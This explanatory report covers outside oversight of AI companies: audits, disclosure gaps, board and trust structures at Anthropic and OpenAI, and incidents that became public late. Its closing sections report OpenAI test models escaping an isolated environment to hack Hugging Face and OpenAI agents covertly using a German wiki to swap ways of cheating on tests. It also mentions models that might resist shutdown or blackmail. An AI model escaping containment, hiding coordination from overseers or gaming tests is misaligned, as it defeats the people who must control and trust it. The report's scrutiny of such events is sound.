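# Outside oversight of how AI companies govern themselves and speak to the public

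## What is outside oversight of an AI company, and what does it usually miss?

Outside oversight of an AI company means checks on what it does by people who do not run it, including regulators, courts, journalists, academics and specialist testing groups. They concentrate on the models of frontier developers, the companies that build AI at or near the highest current level of capability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that outside assessments dealt mainly with technical systems, often just the model, and rarely with how a company manages risk. This may soon change. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

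An AI company's internal governance and corporate communications get much less outside attention than its models. Internal governance is the boards, committees, policies, controls and reporting lines through which a company makes and checks its decisions. Corporate communications are everything a company says, or pays others to say, to the public, the press, investors and lawmakers. Some are technical. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Other communications are political. Money may go to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend without limit but must name its donors. It may also go to a non-disclosing nonprofit, an advocacy body (usually a 501(c)(4), after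 a section of the tax code) that may campaign without naming its donors publicly.

Strictly, a third party is a person or body that is neither the company nor its customer and has no stake in the result of the check. Companies use the term more loosely. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, three advocacy groups quoted in NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government report, count a company's own audits as first-party and audits by contracted vendors as second-party. By that standard, much "third-party" testing does not qualify. Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and even testers who take no fee depend on the developer's goodwill for access.

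### Transparency, evaluation, verification and audit

Transparency, evaluation and verification are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things. Suppose a company claims that its model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a test set for AI safety. Transparency is the company's release of information, in this case the figure and perhaps the requests and scoring rules behind it. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or an organisation, such as by putting the requests to the model and counting the refusals. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, in this case by rerunning the test on the same version of the model to see whether the result is again 94%.

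An audit is broader. A qualified party systematically examines evidence to check whether stated information is accurate or whether a company meets a standard. An auditor would also ask whether the developer ran the tests that its own policy requires, which models it tested, and what managers did about bad results. An internal audit team checks the company's controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. An external auditor might be an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government has approved to assess AI companies or systems. Because audits vary widely in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give.

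A company can do well on one form of oversight and badly on others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the drop, but most of the developers with earlier scores also went down. Companies tended to publish evaluations, but without enough detail about the method for an outsider to repeat them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

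### Why testing a model does not test the company

Two companies with identical copies of one model can pose different risks to the public. At one, the head of safety might be able to stop a release and take a dispute to the board, while at the other, the head of product decides alone, in the week that a rival launches. Every test of the model would give the same result at both companies, so testing the model would not reveal this difference.

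A company's staff may use a less restricted version of a model than its customers do. The customer version has refusal training, content filters and limited permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that staff may get, which comply with any request and sometimes have access to private code or the power to start training runs. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite the model's standing instructions. Customers, rivals and outside researchers don't see this internal use, so it produces none of the complaints and news stories that expose faults in a public product.

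Companies often use their AI systems internally before releasing them, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points to evidence that this period is sometimes long. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. A test that finishes the day before public release may therefore come months after the model began doing real work. Internal use can also continue after release, but Kwon and Casper count only systems that a company keeps to itself as internal deployments. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy it too. The wider definition seems more useful, since a model already on sale can still do damage inside a training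 system.

The clearest recent case did not involve a released product. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California has since sued. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on this yet. The allegation concerns where the company ran its tests and who was overseeing them, which a score for the model's hacking ability would not show.

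Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of treating a correct finding about one part as a finding about the whole. An assessor might examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal variant, or the company might loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe alone may be unsafe together. A company may also secure its public product well but its stored model poorly, and a thief who copies the model gets it without the product's safeguards. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole. Model testing is still useful, and they note that British and American government testers have found faults that developers then fixed before release.

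### The information gap and the conflict of interest

Part of the case for outside checks is that outsiders lack information and resources that AI companies have. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of imbalance between the companies and people who seek evidence from them, including access to the model, records of how it behaves in use, expertise and computing power. The likely result is what economists call adverse selection. Suppose one developer spends six months on safety work and another spends two weeks, and both announce that they have tested with care. Customers who cannot verify the announcements have no reason to pay the careful developer more, so it bears a cost its rival avoids, and competition favors the rival. Brundage and colleagues make this argument for audits, saying that companies can compete on the quality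 of their safety work if outsiders can observe it.

The gap also leaves room for safety-washing, which the essay *Beware safety-washing* defines as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety high priority.

The adverse-selection argument assumes that buyers care about safety and cannot detect its absence. The second assumption is doubtful for everyday faults, which users find quickly, but it looks sound for rare disasters or lax control over an unreleased model. The pattern of disclosure also fits the argument. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five landed in the middle of the index. The researchers interpret this as a sign that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one.

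The conflict of interest is a separate problem that would remain even if every employee were honest. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company that gains revenue and market position by releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also describe the risk of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

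Developers have their own reasons to find faults, because incidents are expensive. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, and Brundage and colleagues say much the same about audits. That is fair, since insiders see far more than outside assessors do. But their employer still has an interest in what they conclude.

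### What companies have good reason to keep confidential

Companies reply that they cannot publish everything, and for some records they are right. Charnock and colleagues discuss the objections to disclosing information about models in internal use. How a developer divides its computing power, or which tasks it gives its models, can reveal its research strategy to a competitor. Details of safeguards can help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Some test material is dangerous in itself, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Disclosure can also affect a company's reputation, and admitting that its models run for long periods with little human review may attract regulators.

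Some of these reasons for withholding information are stronger than others. Security and the risk of misuse are strong reasons, and for some material they may remain so permanently. Trade secrets are a good reason for a time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting them through delayed release or rough summaries. Embarrassment is a very weak reason, because regulators ought to hear about practices that would alarm them. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove the risk of embarrassment, but argue that finding such practices early is in the company's own interest.

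Even the strong reasons for keeping records secret count mainly against publishing them, and much less against showing them to a few qualified people under a duty of secrecy. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction in a proposal for a leading AI conference. Authors would publish their evidence by default and show it to a confidential panel where publication is risky. If even the panel could not see the evidence, they would have to weaken the claim. Evidence that nobody outside may examine could serve as context, but could not support a statement that a model is safe enough to release.

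Companies could disclose much of their internal governance with little security risk. Knowing who may approve a release or how a safety team can appeal would hardly help an attacker, though a list of staff with access to unreleased models could. IBM's score of 95 in the transparency index suggests that companies could disclose much more than they do. But suppliers to businesses disclose more as a group than companies with consumer products, so disclosure may harm IBM less than it would harm OpenAI.

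### Company accounts and safety decisions

Financial reporting already combines secrecy with outside checks. Companies listed on a US exchange must publish annual accounts in a standard form and have an outside auditor examine them. The auditor sees contracts and ledgers that investors never see, then publishes an opinion on the accounts. Brundage and colleagues conclude from this that independent people can review highly sensitive information, and that checking particular figures works best when combined with checking the controls that produced them. They also warn that the public expects such audits to rule out fraud, which is more than auditors promise.

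Someone who wants to know how a private AI company decided to release a model has much less information, mainly the company's own system card and whatever outside testers had permission to publish. Regulators may know little more. Kwon and Casper note that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data or any way to verify the summaries independently. A stock-market listing would not solve this, because financial auditors examine revenue and debts, not whether a safety team wanted more time before a release. Kwon and Casper look instead to industries where regulators oversee safety directly. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before they test.

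### One sentence and the records behind it

To confirm a company's claim that "we tested this model thoroughly before release", an outsider would need the records below. The last column gives the usual situation, though individual developers differ. "May not exist" means outsiders generally cannot tell whether the company ever made the record.

| Words | Record needed | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
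| "We" | Names of the testers, who paid them and on what terms | Names partly public; terms confidential |
| "tested" | Test questions, scoring rules and full results | Headline scores public; much of the rest confidential |
| "tested" | A log of every test run, including unreported ones | Confidential; a complete log may not exist |
| "this model" | Proof that testers had the released version, with the same filters and tools | Partly public; a full comparison may not exist |
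| "thoroughly" | A plan, older than the results, of what would count as enough testing | Safety framework public; a plan for this model may not exist |
| "before release" | Dates of first internal use, of each test and of the decision | Release date public; most others confidential |
| The whole sentence | A record of who approved the release, who objected and what reply they got | Confidential; written objections may not exist |

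Outside testers may evaluate a different version of a model from the one the public gets. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved before the model was finished) as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI also describes giving outside teams early checkpoints of GPT-5. Early access gives testers more time, but results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, therefore proposes that reports state whether results came from a version other than the released one, and whether anyone ran evaluations on earlier versions and left them out. Without a full log, readers can't tell whether ten published passes came from ten tests or thirty.

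Many of the confidential records certainly exist. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups use internal resources, including checkpoints, source code, evaluation data and technical documentation. The records in the table that may not exist are mostly records of judgement, such as the plan, the objection and the reply.

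"Thoroughly" is the hardest word to check because no agreed standard defines it. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that when developers report that outside testers found no dangerous increase in weapons capability, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for their threshold. Even a complete set of tests would leave some doubt. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. For outsiders to be able to check its claim, a developer would have to name the model version, the tests, the pass marks it set beforehand, how many weeks outside testers had, and who approved the release.

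## Who controls the leading AI companies, and how much of that is public?

Anyone can now find out who chooses the directors of the leading AI companies, but it is much harder to find out who decides that a model is safe enough to release. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose their main owners, voting rights and financial risks. Four of the five developers below are now listed or belong to listed groups, including Anthropic, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and the best record of who controls it is a set of conditions it agreed with two state attorneys general in 2025.

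| Developer | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can stop a release | Main public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust, for a majority of seats; stockholders, led by the founders, for the rest | Management, or the board above it | Share-sale prospectus |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Management, or the Foundation's safety committee | Attorneys general's conditions |
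| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's stockholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Google's management and internal councils | Alphabet's annual filings; Google's safety framework |
| Meta | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of votes | Management, or the board above it | Annual filings; safety framework |
| xAI | SpaceX's stockholders, chiefly Elon Musk | SpaceX's management, or the board above it | SpaceX's prospectus and later filings |

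Only OpenAI's documents give a named body outside management an explicit power to halt a release. Most of the other entries in the third column follow from ordinary company law, under which managers decide and a board that disagrees can overrule or replace them. Safety frameworks sometimes add detail, though a company can rewrite these policies far more easily than its charter. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework left the main judgements about a model's safeguards to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

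### The founders' share in Anthropic

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published its filing on 26 October. The sale and a private placement raised more than $107 billion, making the listing the largest in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

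Public investors in Anthropic get very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. The public can buy only Class A, which has one vote per share. Business partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including elections for the board seats that the trust does not fill. The Class F share has no claim on profits, and its percentage of the vote stays the same no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues.

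The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each member has one vote, so any four can normally decide how the share votes. Some decisions need a higher threshold, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. The founders also own ordinary shares, which give them votes on top of the 50.1%.

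This arrangement has no expiry date, but it ends if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, which starts a 450-day transition. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that Anthropic then redeems the Class F share for nothing. Four of the seven founders could therefore leave without ending the arrangement, and two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the votes under the normal majority rule.

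Once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders will decide general questions and elect the directors the trust does not choose. They still could not replace the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, an arrangement companies once used to slow hostile takeovers.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

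Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and is chaired by the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah. Anthropic says that trustees hold no equity in the company and do not share in its profits. They elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the Trust as a way to give experts in AI and ethics the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board. The Trust elects directors through a single Class T share, which has no economic value and no vote on general matters.

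The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, but its power over the fourth seat seems to be more limited. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust fills three seats alone and nominates a seventh director, but it cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The HeadTopics piece is a partly AI-written summary of a CTV story and would be weak evidence by itself, but thezvi, a newsletter whose author read the filing closely, also treats one of the Trust's seats as a special case.

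If this account is right, the Trust can reach a majority only with a director the founders' side has accepted. Daniela Amodei already sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors in that role, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power, which means that the Trust's control over the board legally allows a founder to sit on a committee that can limit the Trust.

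For about five months in 2026, the Trust also had the right to a board majority but did not use it. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority. In May one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found that the seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three Trust appointees and three other directors. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei broke ties.

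The trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model they think is dangerous, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the prospectus that they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive either. They could replace directors, who could then overrule or replace the managers. Acting through the board might work for a slow dispute over strategy, but it looks poorly suited to a launch planned for the following week unless directors already share the trustees' concern. The pre-listing charter also entitled the Trust to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

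### Who can overrule the Trust

Before the listing, Anthropic said that a supermajority of stockholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not how large that supermajority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that trustees who knew investors could remove their powers might never dare to oppose them. It also complained that publishing the percentage would have done Anthropic little harm. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described this provision as a "kill switch" for investors. When loops examined the charter in October, it contained no way for stockholders to override the Trust without its consent, so any such rule was probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

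The balance of power has since moved towards insiders. On thezvi's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which count only on certain matters. Anthropic allocates these shares almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. This arrangement makes it harder for outside investors to remove a trust that costs them money. It is less reassuring if the founders themselves misjudge a risk, because the people the Trust is meant to check hold much of the power to overrule it.

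The founders and the Trust operate inside a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure protects directors who give up profit for safety more than it requires them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by HeadTopics, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors faced a duty to accept Elon Musk's high offer. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors besides the price.

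Delaware law does not say how much weight each interest must get, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance them. In a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic is large enough that the $2 million threshold applies, so now that it is listed, a small investment fund could bring such a suit, though courts defer heavily to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. A person harmed by a model cannot bring this kind of claim without owning shares. A company can also give up its public benefit status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, founded as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024.

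### What was new in the filing

Much of the outline was known before 26 October. Anthropic had described the Trust in 2023, and anyone could obtain its charter. The Information and then Reuters reported on the founders' voting plan in September, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts. But four days before the filing, the Trust's governing provisions were still undisclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article.

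The filing confirmed the founders' voting power and included the plan for a board without them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the filing's exhibits, Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The Google term matters for safety because delaying a model could mean missed revenue, although no public evidence shows that the term has affected a release.

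Anthropic's seven versions of the S-1 all became public together, and The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, compares them. The first draft contained no founder share and left control with the Trust. A later amendment added the 50.1%. Outsiders can see that the founders strengthened their position during the months of confidential review, but not who proposed the change, whether the trustees objected, or what the board discussed.

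According to the same commentary, the edits suggest that SEC staff pressed Anthropic on its business figures. For example, Anthropic replaced a projection of revenue per employee, based on recent sales, with a figure based on past results. This scrutiny is useful, but it concerns how the company describes its business to investors. The prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged its accuracy or adequacy. Investors can sue over false statements in the prospectus, which gives the company a strong reason to be careful, but no independent party has checked the safety claims.

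### Ninety-odd pages of risk

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, while International Business Times Australia puts the figure at about 94. Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and of damage that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover. It also says that if AI helps build its successors, new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard.

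Long lists of risks are normal in a prospectus, the IPO scholar Jay Ritter told CBS News. Companies include them partly to protect themselves, because an investor who was warned of a danger will find it harder to sue if it happens. A long list is therefore poor evidence of unusual honesty or unusual danger. The blog thezvi argued that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company.

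Risk factors are of limited use for oversight, mainly because they mostly describe what could go wrong. Anthropic warns that there may be too little time to test a model, but outsiders can't tell from that warning whether it has already released one after less testing than its staff wanted. The company also warns that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, without identifying which models, if any, it has held back for that reason.

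### OpenAI's bargain with two states

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that it may list as early as 2027. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business in a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under a nonprofit parent now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's, but it controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove directors.

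The restructuring needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because both supervise charities. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. This condition is stricter than the general rule for public benefit corporations, which lets directors balance the two.

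The conditions also keep the safety and security committee within the Foundation. The committee can review how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require changes or stop a release, even if the thresholds in OpenAI's policy would allow it. Its chair at the time of the agreement, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could attend the company's board meetings but could not be a director of the company. On paper, the committee's powers are a more direct check than any the Anthropic trustees have.

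The committee's independence is less certain. When the restructuring took effect, the other members of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so the people overseeing the company were nearly the same as those being overseen. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who were not also on the company's board. The conditions did not require the committee to publish its minutes or announce when it had delayed a model, so it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether it never used its power or used it often in private.

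Formal power over a board can also fail under pressure, as it did in 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned five days later. A stock market listing would bring new pressure. One critic quoted by Fortune expects that, if the structure lowers OpenAI's value to investors, the company may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The critic has identified the agreement's main weakness, which is that it depends on the willingness of two elected officials and their successors to enforce it.

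### DeepMind, Meta and xAI inside their parents

The other three developers publish less about AI decisions, although their parent companies are subject to the same securities laws as Anthropic. This is partly because the parent companies are so large. A listed company must disclose what would matter to an investor in the whole group, and Alphabet earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from advertising. Delaying one model for a month, or releasing it over a safety team's objection, might not matter enough to require disclosure. In its filings, Alphabet reports its spending on AI and warns in general terms that AI products could cause harm, but it does not explain how Google DeepMind decided to release a particular version of Gemini.

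Google's safety framework is more informative than Alphabet's financial reports on this point. Its February 2025 version named councils, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, that could review and approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold. The councils were made up entirely of insiders, and Google did not commit to publishing their decisions.

Zuckerberg holds enough votes at Meta that outside stockholders can raise a safety issue but cannot outvote him on it. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting activists who tried to raise child safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Lawsuits evidently had more effect than stockholder votes. In October Meta announced a new class of nonvoting stock that would help preserve Zuckerberg's control, and a stockholder promptly challenged it in a Delaware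 court.

SpaceX absorbed xAI before going public in June 2026, and the listing brought xAI's business under public reporting rules for the first time. According to The Straits Times, the listing concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic plans to divide it among seven founders. But the duty to disclose applies to SpaceX as a group, and xAI appears in its filings as one part alongside rocket launches and satellite internet. Investors can learn about the AI division's costs and major legal risks without learning who at xAI has the authority to block a release.

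### What the filings leave out

A stock market listing does produce some precise information. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, disclosed in *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) that on 27 November, eight days after trading began, he had exercised options on 830,000 of the company's shares at $1.299 each and sold them for about $90 to $92 each. Senior executives must report such trades within two business days, but no comparable rule covers their votes to release a model.

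Board committees are a similar case. KSL names two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The public knows that the committee exists and who was on it at the time of the filing, but not how often it meets, what test results it sees, whether it hears from staff who disagree with management, or whether it has ever asked for a delay. The findings of any internal audit team are also private.

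Stockholders in a Delaware company can ask to inspect board minutes if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, but usually under a duty of confidentiality. Minutes more often become public through litigation. The Legal 500 advises directors negotiating with a controlling owner to assume that a judge will read their minutes, and to write them accordingly. That advice probably makes minutes more careful, and perhaps less frank about disagreement.

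Securities law makes dissent public only when a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. The company must then disclose the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about it. Anthropic was still private when Kreps left in May, so this rule did not apply, and loops could only presume that the reason was a conflict of interest. If a Trust-appointed director resigned over a release today, Anthropic would have to disclose the disagreement. The rule would not cover a director who objected, lost the vote and stayed on, or a head of safety who was not a director.

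The reasons for decisions are the least visible to the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of its mission, includes closing commentary from the Trust but is still the company's assessment of itself. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei says she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. To judge whether the Trust or a safety committee affects what Anthropic releases, an outsider would need a record of at least one case in which managers wanted to go ahead and the overseers disagreed, including who prevailed and why.

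## Which events inside AI companies became public only late, and how?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, beginning the best-known clash between an AI company's overseers and its managers. The public heard about the dismissal the same day, but important evidence behind it took about two years to come out, and some is still confidential. Three incidents in 2026 took about three months to become public, and for part of that time the companies had not noticed them either. A duty to disclose would have shortened some of these delays much more than others.

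### Altman's dismissal and the unpublished report

The board's announcement gave one reason for removing Altman, which was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" and this hindered the directors in doing their job (reproduced in Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). The directors gave no examples, so employees and investors had to guess whether the dispute was about safety, money or personal conduct. Most of the staff threatened to leave. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

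In December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. OpenAI released a summary of the review in March 2024, on the day it announced Altman's return to the board. According to the summary, WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. It found that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

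As OODA Loop (2024) notes, OpenAI never published WilmerHale's report. The few paragraphs of findings it did publish leave out which of Altman's statements the directors thought misleading and whether those statements were misleading. WilmerHale was also not strictly a third party, because the board that hired it had taken office in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI decided how much to make public.

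Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, hinted at what was missing in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024). They said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. In May, six months after Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2024) reported an interview in which Toner said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

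Toner was a party to the dispute, so her account calls for some caution, but it suggests that WilmerHale's finding about safety is narrower than it sounds. A board gets most of its information about safety from the chief executive. Directors who can't trust that information can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them.

### What Musk's lawsuit added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024 over its move from a nonprofit towards a for-profit business. Altman's dismissal was a side issue in the case, but lawyers could question witnesses about it under oath.

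The most useful testimony came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. In a deposition in October 2025, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Journalists had described the memo earlier that year, but OpenAI did not mention it in its summary of the WilmerHale review. Sutskever also said that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. His testimony supports both sides to some extent, because the directors had detailed complaints that they never made public, but acted on them without an inquiry that might have shown which were true.

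Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding at once and dismissed the case. The Free Press Journal reports that Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it was not asked to decide whether the old board was right about Altman.

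A lawsuit can evidently inform outsiders even when the plaintiff loses, but nobody can count on someone filing one. Sutskever's account got on the record only because a very rich plaintiff sued over a different grievance.

### A hacked forum and a German wiki

In 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which summarises a New York Times report. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, the FBI or any other authority, on the grounds that the forum held no customer data. The newspaper revealed the breach more than a year later.

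The public did not know at first that in 2026 OpenAI's AI agents had begun using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the first post went up on 24 May, and in June a moderator noticed the traffic and began deleting pages. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the site, apparently by hand. The posts stopped the next day.

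OpenAI told the public nothing until outsiders found the posts. The Nightingale Collective, a group of researchers, found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and showed their findings to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the story the next day.

It is still unclear who at OpenAI knew, and when. The Reuters story, republished by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, cites two people who said officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The visits in June suggest that at least some employees knew much earlier. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI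 denies that its lawyers discouraged it. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company's public statement did not cover what it had known or when.

OpenAI explained that it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend, as a research question and reported it in research publications such as system cards. It handled the Hugging Face breach differently because that was a security incident. The distinction is reasonable up to a point, but a system card describes a model's general tendencies, so the moderator who spent June deleting pages could not have used one to find out whose agents they were. OpenAI also said that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed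 a European code of practice with reporting deadlines for serious incidents.

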